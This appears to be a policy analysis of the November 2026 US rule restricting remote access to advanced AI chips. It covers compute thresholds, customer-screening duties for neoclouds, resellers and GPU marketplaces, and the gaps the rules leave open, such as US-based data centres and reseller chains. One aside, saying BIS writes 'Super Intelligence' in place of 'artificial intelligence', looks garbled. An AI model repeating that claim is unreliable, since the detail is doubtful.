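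In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviewed applications to sell certain chips to China, and it also added customer screening to the export rules. Under one condition in the text filed with the Federal Register, the recipient would have to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The government also drafted a new global rule on chip exports but withdrew it in March 2026.

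Some exporters had been unsure whether the 2023 requirement survived the end of the Diffusion Rule. In guidance released on 31 May 2026 (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026), BIS confirmed that it still covered restricted-country companies' subsidiaries abroad (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The guidance settled who could receive the chips, but how the rules applied to renting them was still unclear when BIS announced the remote-access rule on 15 November.

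### What triggers the new licence requirement

The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. Anyone who exports covered items, re-exports them from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the items are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to or for restricted-country companies.

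The rule covers advanced AI chips, the computers and servers that contain them, and associated software and technology. Most of these items are listed under 3A090 and 4A090 on the US control list. The rule still applies if a supplier builds the chips into a foreign-made server. US export law often ignores a small share of American content in a foreign product, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a re-exporter cannot use this allowance for the chips if it has reason to know of the restricted use.

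The headquarters test covers companies that the 2024 proposal could have missed. For example, the Delaware subsidiary of a widely held Chinese company is a restricted-country company under the remote-access rule because its ultimate parent is in China. National Law Review's analysis counts 22 countries in Group D:5, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24, but China is on every version of the list.

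The words "to or for" extend the rule beyond the customer that signs the contract. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's preamble, which describes a data centre renting to a customer from an unrestricted country. That customer trains AI models for a company from a restricted country, takes part in the training, or provides the company with models. (BIS writes "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules said "artificial intelligence".) So if a Dutch company rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Shanghai, the data centre's chip supplier may need a licence even though the data centre has no Chinese customer. Training for someone else is easy enough to recognise in a contract, but "providing" a model is broader, and it is harder to say how a chip seller two steps away would learn of it.

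### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

BIS did not translate the limit into numbers of chips. National Law Review's analysis made the conversion from manufacturers' performance figures:

| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack with 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
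| GB300 rack with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The 758 H100s would fill 95 servers of eight chips each. If each server draws about 10 kilowatts, they would need roughly 1 megawatt before cooling. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so the new rule can apply to much smaller sites. The limit is less than half the 26,900,000 TPP that one customer could have received in a year without a licence under the Diffusion Rule, although that rule counted chips shipped to a buyer and the new limit counts the chips that restricted-country companies can use.

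TPP measures a chip's speed, so the calculation ignores how long the customer rents the chip. A company that rents 758 H100s for a week has access to as much TPP as one that rents them for a year, though it can do only about a fiftieth of the work. Because the threshold is fixed, customers will also reach it with fewer chips as chips get faster. Four of Nvidia's GB300 racks are now enough.

Lawyers disagree about whose access counts towards the limit. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that companies covered by the rule receive at a site, which suggests adding their access together. Katten refers to more than 12,000,000 TPP for "a" restricted-country company, which suggests counting each company separately, and advises data centres to track computing power by customer group. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, their combined total of about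 19 million TPP exceeds the limit, but each company's 6.3 million does not.

The combined reading fits BIS's language better. Its summary describes data centres that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute to companies" from the restricted countries, which ties the volume to the data centre and refers to companies in the plural. This isn't conclusive, since lawyers often use the plural to cover a single company too. A cautious operator would add up the compute it supplies to all customers from those countries until BIS says otherwise.

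The same limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, which are separate sites that share computing resources or workloads as one system. The link can be digital, and Katten includes sites that balance work between them or replicate each other's data. An operator with 400 H100s in Oslo and 400 in Stockholm, all rented to one Chinese company and managed as a single pool, would be over the limit. The definition is less clear where two sites exchange some data but run most jobs separately, and how far a buyer could use this to stay below the limit is a separate question.

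### The screening records that a chip seller must obtain

The rule uses the same definition of knowledge as the 2024 proposal, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking about a data centre's customers. In a note to section 744.24, BIS also expects the seller to obtain "sufficient information" about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and to be able to produce it on request.

Suppose the Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen wants to rent 2,000 H100s from a neocloud in Norway. The neocloud first has to order the servers. Its supplier must ask what checks the neocloud has made on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the neocloud has checked properly, it will have found the parent in Shenzhen. The 2,000 chips come to 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the limit, so the supplier has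 to apply for a licence before shipping.

If the neocloud refuses to answer or cannot, that is a red flag, and BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. A data centre that has promised its customers confidentiality is therefore treated much like one with something to hide. The supplier might be able to resolve the doubt with other evidence, but relying on it would be risky, and a large supplier with plenty of buyers has little reason to take that risk.

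Whether a customer needs a licence depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the required checks must also cover control and owners who are merely located in a restricted country. BIS wrote in the preamble that it wanted to prevent companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review. Suppose a Chinese company sells 60 per cent of its Singapore business to investors elsewhere but keeps the right to appoint the managers. Whether the business still has a Chinese "ultimate parent" is debatable, and Holland & Knight thinks BIS is stretching the term to include control as well as ownership.

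Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and includes a company's access in the licence requirement if the company is merely located in a restricted country or controlled by people there. That seems to merge the licence test with the broader checks. It may still be sensible compliance practice, because a seller that finds Chinese control will struggle to argue that it had no warning.

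BIS's summary of the rule also lists data centres among the companies that have to perform "robust due diligence". For most of them, the immediate pressure to do this comes from their suppliers. A neocloud that wants more chips has to produce records that satisfy the seller, while one that has finished expanding faces fewer questions. The "sufficient information" standard is looser than the 2024 proposal's fixed list of customer data, so two suppliers could reasonably ask the same data centre for different things.

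### Chips already in place

The rule also applies to data centres that already have their chips. If the Norwegian neocloud rents its machines to European universities and a year later signs the Singapore company as a customer, BIS treats the change to a restricted use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though no machine has moved. The neocloud would then need its own licence. WilmerHale notes that this duty falls on whoever possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. It also notes that foreign data centres run by US companies are not exempt.

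For shipments made without a licence on or after 19 November 2026, the supplier must tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use will need BIS's approval, and that the recipient must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. BIS can also tell a particular company that it needs a licence for specified items or destinations, which lets BIS act on a suspicious deal without first publishing a new rule.

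Data centres already providing restricted-country companies with "significant" computing power had 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Counting from publication, that period ends on 17 February 2027. BIS did not define "significant" here, but WilmerHale and Katten take it to mean more than the 12,000,000 TPP limit. Operators must have the licence by the deadline, so an application still under review then may not be enough. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, operators that miss the deadline risk future export restrictions.

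The usual licence exceptions do not apply, but BIS will decide on licence applications case by case. That is milder than its policy for direct sales. Katten reports that BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to sell advanced chips to restricted-country companies, apart from some lower-performance chips going to China or Macau. A Chinese company could therefore, in principle, get permission to rent chips that BIS would almost certainly not let it buy.

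### The exclusion for recommender systems

No licence is needed if restricted-country companies use the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or sorts a social network's feed. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates new text, images, video or software does not qualify.

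The supplier must send BIS a report that names the customer and states how much TPP the customer will use and what checks the supplier has made. Everyone involved may find it hard to confirm that the use stays exclusive. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and a provider that rents out bare machines cannot see the customer's software. BIS seems to be relying mainly on the report and the customer's promise.

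Katten also found that one passage of BIS's preamble contradicts the regulatory text on data centres that serve recommender systems. The regulatory text excludes them, but the passage gives them 90 days to continue, after which they would need a licence. The regulatory text normally prevails in such a conflict, and BIS's summary agrees with it, but Katten still recommends confirming that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

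### The older control and its 50 per cent test

In the same document, BIS reinterpreted the 2023 control in section 744.23 of the EAR on chips "for an entity" in the restricted group. According to the preamble, the phrase has always covered exports on behalf of such a company as well as shipments to it. In BIS's two examples, the company is either the buyer, directly or through someone else, or the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, with more than 50 per cent of the total computing power.

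The second test is based on a share, not an amount, so it can apply to a data centre far below the new limit. The table shows how the two controls would apply to a single Chinese company renting H100s abroad, assuming the supplier knew of the plan when it shipped the chips.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s the company uses | Share of the total | Aggregate TPP used | New control applies | Older control applies |
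|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.9 million | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 23.7 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 31.7 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 7.9 million | No | No |

The first row looks odd because a supplier would need a licence for a room of 100 chips, while a customer with more than eight times as many chips in a large data centre would not trigger either control. The difference arises because the older control depends on whom the exporter was really supplying, and a small site with one dominant Chinese user may in effect be that user's own data centre. BIS's wording does not make clear what happens when two unrelated Chinese companies use 30 per cent each, since neither is the primary user in the ordinary sense but together they exceed 50 per cent.

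BIS considers this the correct reading of a rule in force since November 2023, so it could treat earlier exports as violations. It says companies that broke the requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". National Law Review's analysis objects that this makes the ban on renting retroactive, after several years in which many companies in China and Southeast Asia believed they were acting lawfully.

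### What the rule leaves out

The rule's largest omission is computing power rented from sites in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips that an American supplier sends to a data centre in Virginia have not left the country. BIS also refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary. National Law Review therefore concludes that the rule does not reach US sites. The older control seems to have the same limit, because it too depends on an export, re-export or foreign transfer.

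Under this rule, a Chinese company could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone applying for a licence, though other restrictions might still affect particular customers or purposes. The 2024 proposal would have covered many of these rentals, but it appears never to have become binding, so neither measure currently requires American cloud providers to screen Chinese customers who use their US data centres.

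This seems easier to explain as law than as policy. BIS works through controls on goods, and it is easier to attach a condition to a shipment abroad than to regulate a service at home. Customers in the United States, or at least their providers, are also within reach of American courts and investigators. But the threat BIS describes, Chinese companies training advanced AI models on US chips, does not depend on where the data center is.

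The rule also does not depend on the size of a training run. It does not require anyone to report a run of 10^26 FLOP or any other size, and it does not limit what a customer with no connection to a restricted country can train. This makes it much narrower than the academic proposals for screening, which also address dangerous models built by companies from friendly countries. An operator may serve restricted-country companies without a licence if their access stays at or below 12,000,000 TPP and the older control does not apply.

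Some chips need a licence because of their destination, regardless of who will use them. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries subject to this requirement, citing the risk that buyers there will divert chips to others. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on the parties, the chips and their quantity. The exemption does not apply to section 744.24, so an American cloud provider's data centre in Malaysia may be exempt from the destination requirement but still need a licence because of its Chinese customers.

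Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates as a sixth country with a new licence requirement, but BIS's summary names only the other five. The difference probably comes from the end of the Diffusion Rule. The October 2023 rules already required a licence for the Emirates, according to Mondaq's list from that year, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule restores the earlier requirements for that group of countries. Chips bound for the Emirates therefore seem to need a licence, but it is better to call the requirement restored than new.

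### Does BIS have the authority?

The legal dispute is about whether BIS has regulated the export of chips or the sale of a service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS the power to control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to be claiming broader authority, because the rule also covers non-US companies that provide remote access to chips they already have. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR.

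BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" in a passage of the rule that The Vanguard USA quotes from TechCrunch. For new shipments, there is a good argument for this, because the supplier is exporting a physical product, and export controls have long depended on what the recipient intends to do with such products. A licence requirement for chips that will serve a Chinese company's training run resembles one for machine tools that will make missile parts. The requirement does not contradict the earlier advice, because it applies to the sale of the chip, not the rental.

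The argument is weaker for chips that were already serving a Chinese customer before 19 November. When a data centre takes on a new Chinese customer, BIS can at least point to a change of use within a foreign country. With an existing customer, nothing has changed, and it is difficult to see what the "transfer" would be. WilmerHale observes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would give relief from. The rule's coverage of these chips may be the easiest part to challenge.

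BIS's claim about the years since 2023 is also open to doubt. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and Jones Day both say that the earlier controls had allowed renting abroad or failed to prevent it. BIS's press release, BIS (2026), refers to "further aligning" remote access with the controls on physical shipments, which would hardly be necessary if the two had already been aligned. In BIS's favour, the 50 per cent test covers only part of the rental market, and "for an entity" can naturally include a data centre built mainly for one company. But a supplier in 2024 could not have known that the threshold was 50 per cent.

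BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would settle the matter by amending the 2018 law to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to technologies such as AI chips through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the change. That is plausible, although an agency may also ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has, if only to avoid a lawsuit. According to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

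The bill had some support in both parties but had not become law when WilmerHale wrote in November 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again. Until it passes, BIS has to defend the rule under the current 2018 Act.

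## Do the rules reach specialised AI clouds and GPU marketplaces?

A specialised AI cloud company in the US currently has no general legal duty to verify its customers when its chips are in the United States. The 2024 proposal would have imposed that duty on such companies of every size. GPU marketplaces are harder to classify because one company often runs the website while others own the chips, and the proposal did not explain which of them was the provider.

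### US neoclouds under the 2024 proposal

The proposal would almost certainly have covered American neoclouds, because their main product, a rented server on which customers run their own software, fits the definition of an IaaS product. A start-up with 200 GPUs in Texas would have had the same duties as AWS.

A start-up would have found the rules harder to meet than a large cloud would, and the Department of Commerce asked whether small resellers would struggle. Tracing the owners of a Singapore company takes about as much work for a seller with 50 customers as for one with 50,000, and the smaller seller is less likely to employ anyone who knows how to do it. The largest clouds already had KYC policies in 2024 that could keep some Chinese customers from renting the most advanced chips, according to Globes' *בסין משתמשים בשבבי אנבידיה למרות סנקציות שהטיל הבית הלבן* (2024). Many neoclouds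 also specialise in bare machines, so they would have had less information for deciding whether a customer was training a reportable model.

Enforcement would have been difficult too. The department would have learned about most providers from their yearly certifications, so a neocloud that never filed might have gone unnoticed until an investigator traced an attack to its servers. The department had not decided how closely to supervise even the companies it knew about, and was still asking the public whether to require audits and whether to approve every CIP itself.

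A public register of providers might have made the rules easier to enforce, and small companies could have shared a service for screening customers. A wider definition would not have solved either problem.

### What binds a US neocloud now

If a company in Shanghai asks a neocloud in Virginia for 2,000 H100s, neither the 2024 proposal nor the remote-access rule covers the sale, but the neocloud must still obey US sanctions, which the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers. US companies may not deal with people and organisations on OFAC's blocked list, companies at least half owned by blocked parties, or most customers in fully embargoed places such as Iran and North Korea.

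OFAC can fine a company that did not know whom it was dealing with, so the neocloud has good reason to check the customer's name and owners. But sanctions rules do not require a procedure like the CIP, and most Chinese companies are not on the blocked list.

The export rules restrict the services Americans provide as well as the goods they ship. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, a US person needs a licence to provide a service that they know may assist certain end uses, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and military intelligence in China and several other countries. Because the section covers services, it should apply wherever the chips are. This section would require the neocloud to get a licence if the Shanghai company said it was training a model for a Chinese military intelligence agency, but not if the company was building an ordinary shopping assistant.

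Section 744.6 gives specialised AI clouds a reason to ask customers what they plan to run, and to take suspicious answers seriously. But a customer who rents bare-metal servers and gives a plausible commercial purpose will usually pass these checks.

The same neocloud comes under the remote-access rule when it opens a data centre abroad. CoreWeave plans 360 megawatts of capacity in Indonesia by 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Rally After Sell-Off* (2026). It takes roughly 758 H100s to reach the 12,000,000 TPP limit, and these need only about 1 megawatt before cooling, so restricted-country companies could exceed the limit with well under 1 per cent of that capacity. CoreWeave could therefore need a licence to serve a customer from a data centre in Indonesia, but not to serve the same customer from one in Virginia.

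Chip sellers may narrow this difference without a change in the law. After BIS announced the rule, they told neoclouds to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying Nvidia's advanced chips, according to a CNBC report summarised in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* (Singh, 2026). Nvidia itself had earlier said only that it would not sell to companies renting more than half their GPUs to Chinese customers.

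The sellers gave their warning in response to a rule about foreign sites, so it is unclear whether it also covers customers served from US sites. A neocloud that buys chips for both kinds of site has little reason to risk finding out while chips are scarce. But the warning reflects a commercial policy, which sellers could relax if demand fell.

### Who screens whom in a chain of resale?

Neoclouds often sell to other cloud providers. Hyperscalers rent from them because a new data centre takes years to build, according to PYMNTS's *AI Demand Is Fueling the Rise of Neoclouds*, which cites Microsoft's $17.4 billion deal with Nebius. The capacity can then be rented out again before it reaches the end user.

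A US neocloud might lease 4,000 H100s to a US hyperscaler. The hyperscaler rents half of them to a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller's customer is an AI start-up in Shanghai. The table shows who would check whom.

| Sale | 2024 proposal, had it become law | Current rules, chips in the United States | Current rules, chips abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud to hyperscaler | The neocloud establishes that the hyperscaler is a US person | The neocloud observes sanctions and end-use limits | The neocloud also gives its chip supplier information about its customer checks |
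| Hyperscaler to Singapore reseller | The hyperscaler verifies the reseller and its owners, and makes it adopt a CIP | The hyperscaler observes sanctions and end-use limits | The hyperscaler also tells the neocloud who uses the chips, if their contract requires it |
| Reseller to Shanghai start-up | The reseller verifies the start-up and its owners | The reseller makes the checks that its contract with the hyperscaler requires | The reseller also passes on the start-up's details, if its contract requires it |

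Under the 2024 proposal, someone would have had to verify the start-up, but it would have been the company furthest from American regulators.

The Department of Commerce made this less clear in the preamble, where it wrote that a provider would not have to verify a US customer unless a foreign owner joined the account or the customer resold part of it to a foreigner. Taken literally, this would have required the neocloud to start verifying someone once the hyperscaler signed the Singapore deal. The department did not specify whether that meant the hyperscaler, whose identity is not in doubt, or the reseller, which the hyperscaler would already have been checking.

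A longer chain would have raised a more serious problem, because the preamble describes foreign resellers in two ways. The narrower description covers a foreigner with an account at a US provider, and the broader one covers a foreigner that uses any IaaS account to supply others. If the Singapore reseller sold to a second reseller in Malaysia, the Malaysian company would have met only the broader description. Under the narrower one, the Singapore company would have verified the Malaysian company, but it is unclear whether anyone would have had to verify customers further down the chain.

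An American reseller would have counted as a provider, so it would have had to verify its own foreign customers. But its supplier would not have received a list of those customers, even if the reseller had adopted the supplier's customer identification program.

Two neocloud contracts show how little of this a seller needs for its own purposes. Under GMI Cloud's *Reseller Agreement*, the reseller must arrange a line of credit for each order, and GMI can cancel any order that fails its credit and compliance checks. The credit check naturally focuses on the reseller, which owes the money and markets the service to the end customers. Voltage Park's *Compute Services Agreement* defines a user as anyone who reaches the service through the customer's account, so a user can be someone with whom Voltage Park has no contract.

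If the chips are abroad, the remote-access rule gives the neocloud a reason to ask who the hyperscaler's customers are, since its chip supplier will ask who owns the neocloud's own customers. Arguing that its only customer is the American hyperscaler would be risky, because the licence requirement covers computing power supplied "to or for" restricted-country companies, and the Shanghai start-up is one. A cautious neocloud would include in the lease a right to know who the hyperscaler's customers are. The hyperscaler may resist, since it would be giving its customer list to a competitor.

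### Who is the provider on a marketplace?

The 2024 proposal defined a customer as whoever "contracts with an IaaS provider" to create or maintain an account, according to AGORA's copy of the regulatory text. An ordinary cloud company provides both the account and the machine. On a marketplace, the renter may open an account with the platform but get the machine from a host. Whether the rule would reach a marketplace therefore depends on how that platform has arranged its business.

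SF Compute comes closest to an ordinary seller. Under its *Terms of Service* (2025), customers contract with and pay SF Compute, which tries to fill their orders from capacity listed on its market. An American company that sells access this way would have been a provider under the proposal, whether it owned the chips or resold someone else's. Customers may also resell unused capacity if SF Compute has authorised them. These resales take place on the same market, so SF Compute, unlike most sellers after a resale, can still know who ends up with the machine.

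RunPod, by contrast, calls itself "only the venue" that connects hosts with consumers, according to ConductAtlas' *Runpod Not Party to Host-Consumer Interactions* (2026), an archived copy of one clause in its terms. Sacra, which researches private companies, describes a Community Cloud made up of vetted hosts' spare capacity and a Secure Cloud in professional data centres. The "venue" label fits the Community Cloud better. If RunPod rents space in those data centres and sells it under its own name, it is hard to see RunPod as only a venue for the Secure Cloud.

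The clause would not have bound the Department of Commerce in any case. The proposal applied to any US person that "offers" an IaaS product, and a company can offer a product it does not own. RunPod could have argued that the hosts make the offers, but its customers choose, launch and use the machines through RunPod's system.

Vast.ai is the most difficult of these cases. On its marketplace, each rental is a contract between the renter and the host, who may be an individual with a single gaming PC. Read literally, the proposal would have made a US hobbyist an IaaS provider, required to have a written CIP and file a yearly certificate. The hobbyist could hardly have complied, because Vast.ai holds the renter's account and has no established way for hosts to message renters.

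Vast.ai would have been much better placed to make the checks, and there is a reasonable argument that it would have had to. It is a US person because it is a Delaware corporation, according to what appears to be the company's own post in the fast.ai forum thread *Vast.ai*. In its *Data Processing Agreement*, Vast.ai calls itself a "service provider" to the customer. The term comes from privacy law and proves little about export or cloud regulation, but it fits poorly with a claim that the company only introduces people to each other. Vast.ai also sells a "serverless" service that picks machines for the customer and replaces them automatically as demand changes, so a customer of that service is buying from Vast.ai in any ordinary sense.

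The proposal did not rule out treating both the platform and the host as providers. This reading would have been the safest for investigators, but also the most wasteful for everyone else unless the host could rely on the platform's customer checks. A final rule could have allowed the host to do so, as the proposal did for US resellers.

It is unclear whether the rule would have covered a foreign host's server rented out through a US platform. When Nanos, Nishball and Patel tested the service for their review *Vast.ai*, their first machine was in the Czech Republic. The rule would have covered only a "product" that was US-owned or on US territory. If the product was the machine, a Czech host's server would have been outside the rule. If it was the service the customer bought, the rule could have applied, because Vast.ai could have owned the service without owning the chips. The department's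 statement that a reseller's account is an IaaS product supports the second reading, though the department was not writing about marketplaces.

Akash is a token-based network where hosts lease out machines and are paid through a digital wallet. Its developer, Overclock Labs, runs a programme for people who want to lend their home graphics cards. According to Akash's *Terms of Service* (2026) for that programme, the network "facilitates" leases between hosts and users, and a job can run on the machines of several independent hosts. An American host would again have met the proposal's definition. Overclock Labs could check people who open accounts on its own websites, but users of a decentralised network may have other ways to reach the hosts. A regulator that relied on the company alone might miss those users.

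Nvidia operates a platform that is much more clearly a broker. Under its *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, customers and cloud companies find each other without seeing each other's names. The cloud company learns who the customer is only when it accepts the request, and it promises not to try to find out earlier. KYC is still possible because the two sides sign a contract only after the names are known, so the cloud company can screen the customer first and refuse. The cloud company, not Nvidia, would have been the provider under the 2024 proposal.

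The platform could still matter under the remote-access rule, because the parties have to tell Nvidia the capacity, start date and length of their contract. If the data centre is abroad and Nvidia also supplies its chips, Nvidia then has much of the information it needs to compare the deal with the TPP limit. It would be harder for Nvidia to say later that it had no reason to ask about the customer.

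The rule is normally unlikely to affect a small host, because eight H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1 per cent of the limit.

### What sellers ask of their customers

Published terms are an incomplete guide to screening, because sales staff may ask for more than the contract requires or skip steps it describes. But the terms do show what a seller has told its customers to expect.

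| Seller | Whom the requirement covers | What the seller asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SF Compute | Renters | An account application for each user, an onboarding process, prepayment or a credit card, and a sanctions and export declaration |
| RunPod, as archived by ConductAtlas in *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance* (2026) | Users | A sanctions and export declaration |
| Akash | People lending home graphics cards | Name, email address, digital wallet and a sanctions declaration |
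| Nvidia | Both customers and cloud companies | Name, organisation and a business email address |
| GMI Cloud | Resellers | A line of credit for each order, and credit and compliance checks |

The declarations would not keep out most Chinese companies. RunPod and Akash list Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine. SF Compute adds Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, and excludes companies on the Entity List. None lists China, so a Shanghai start-up could truthfully sign all three declarations if neither it nor any of its owners is on a restricted list. That is consistent with the law for chips in the United States, but the declarations are no substitute for the checks expected under the remote-access rule for chips abroad.

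A false declaration gives the seller grounds to close the account and may expose the customer to legal action, but the declaration does not establish who the customer is. SF Compute gives no warranty about its customers' identities. This disclaimer is mainly there to protect the company from claims and does not show that its onboarding is weak. The company also reserves the right to enforce its terms by monitoring how customers use the service.

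Even a small marketplace can run stricter checks. MicroDC, a little-known platform, says in its *Terms of Service* (2026) that both hosts and renters must upload a government identity document and pass a "liveness check", which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. These checks would make it harder to open an account under an invented name, but would do less to reveal who owns the company that the person works for.

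In their review, Nanos and colleagues independently tested the service quality of Vast.ai, a GPU marketplace. They found that it accepted credit cards and cryptocurrency, and that it usually told renters where a machine was but not who owned it. They had to guess the Czech host's name from its internet address. They did not try to rent under a false identity, so their results do not show whether Vast.ai would have noticed one. Vast.ai labels some machines "verified", but the label depends on reliability and performance, not on the renter's identity.

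Regulators have had little opportunity to enforce the newer measures against these sellers, because a proposed rule is not yet binding and the remote-access rule is very recent. Any case about earlier rentals from US data centres would have to rest on sanctions or on older export controls such as section 744.6.

### Do large contracts identify buyers anyway?

Formal screening might add little for the buyers who matter most, because they normally negotiate long contracts. The seller and any bank that lent it money for the chips both want to know whether the customer can pay. A government might therefore get most of the benefit of KYC by asking sellers for records they already have.

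The British neocloud Nscale provides some support for this. It rented 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway to Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (2026), Nscale had a third party investigate both companies. The investment bank Macquarie, which had agreed to lend Nscale $105 million, also required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and report anything suspicious. These private checks identified the Chinese parent, which the 2024 proposal would not have counted as a beneficial owner.

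But nobody refused the sale, which was reportedly legal, and the checks did not make the information public. Spring's role emerged only when Nscale filed to sell shares in the United States, and even then only in the loan agreement, not the main filing. Macquarie also had an unusually strong reason to look closely, because Spring provided $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025. A lender might look much less closely at a customer that provided 1 per cent.

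Some large rentals involve neither a long contract nor a lender. PYMNTS reported that many neoclouds rent out chips by the hour or month to customers who need them for a short burst of training. If a customer pays in advance, the payment leaves a record of where the money came from, but the seller loses its main commercial reason to investigate the customer, which is the risk of default.

Cryptocurrency platforms can also weaken the record. Globes described platforms whose contracts identify the buyer and seller only by strings of letters and numbers. Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner who supplied AI servers this way, said that even he might not know who the buyer was. Chinese companies often added another layer by buying through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere.

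A decentralised GPU service can supply a large cluster. Joseph Tse, a former employee of a Shanghai AI start-up, said the company turned to one after it was unable to rent from AWS. He said the service put together more than 400 servers with H100 chips in a Californian data centre so that the start-up could train its model. This is one person's account from 2024.

At eight chips per server, the start-up would have had about 3,200 H100s. Those chips would have needed about two and a half years to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent of their peak speed, so a reporting threshold at that level would probably not have caught the project. Their aggregate TPP was more than four times the limit in the remote-access rule, but that rule would not apply to a data centre in California. If a US person had offered the service, the customer checks in the 2024 proposal would have required that person to find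 out who the start-up was before renting it the machines.

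## Do the rules reach foreign clouds and data centres abroad?

The 2024 proposal would have reached a foreign cloud only if it resold capacity from an American one. The remote-access rule applies to many more foreign clouds, because it depends on whose technology is in the chips, not on who owns the data centre. A British company with Nvidia chips in Norway would have had no duties under the proposal, but it may now need an American licence to serve a Chinese customer. Neither measure covers a foreign cloud whose chips are outside US jurisdiction.

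### Four kinds of foreign provider

The table assumes that the provider gives a Chinese company more than 12,000,000 TPP, the limit in the remote-access rule.

| Provider | 2024 proposal, had it become law | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| A US cloud's foreign subsidiary with its own machines | Not covered | Covered if the machines are abroad |
| A foreign reseller of a US cloud's capacity | Covered through its US supplier | Covered if the machines are abroad |
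| A foreign company with its own US-controlled chips | Not covered | Covered if the machines are abroad |
| A foreign company with chips outside US jurisdiction | Not covered | Not covered |

The proposal excluded foreign subsidiaries, so its effect on a US cloud would have depended on which company in the group owned the servers and signed the contract. Suppose a Shanghai company rented 2,000 H100s from a US cloud's German subsidiary. If the subsidiary owned the servers, nobody would have had to verify the customer. If the American parent owned them, the subsidiary would have looked like a foreign reseller, and the parent would have had to make it screen its customers, although it is unclear whether an internal arrangement between the two would have counted as an account. A group could have avoided the duty by putting both the servers and the contracts in the subsidiary's name.

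That would not help under the remote-access rule, which has no exception for American operators abroad. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that President Trump has recently talked about further limits on data centres that US companies run abroad, but that it is unclear what policy, if any, will follow.

Whether the remote-access rule applies to a foreign reseller now depends on where the machines are. Suppose a Singapore reseller rents 1,000 H100s from a Japanese data centre and sells the capacity to a start-up in Shanghai. The start-up gets 15.8 million TPP, which counts towards the limit because BIS included "direct or indirect access". But the Japanese operator's records show only the Singapore company, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to find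 out more. If the reseller had rented the same chips in Virginia, the rule would not apply.

US jurisdiction over a foreign company's chips rests on the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can bring a product made entirely outside the United States under US export controls if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if its maker used equipment designed in the United States. A chip made in Taiwan and installed in Norway can therefore be subject to US law. In October 2023, BIS extended the rule to advanced chips going anywhere in the world to or for a company from a restricted country, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). BIS kept this worldwide scope when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, as A&O Shearman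 notes.

Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) compares the control on chips inside foreign-made servers to the "see-through" treatment of American weapons components, which remain controlled when built into any foreign system.

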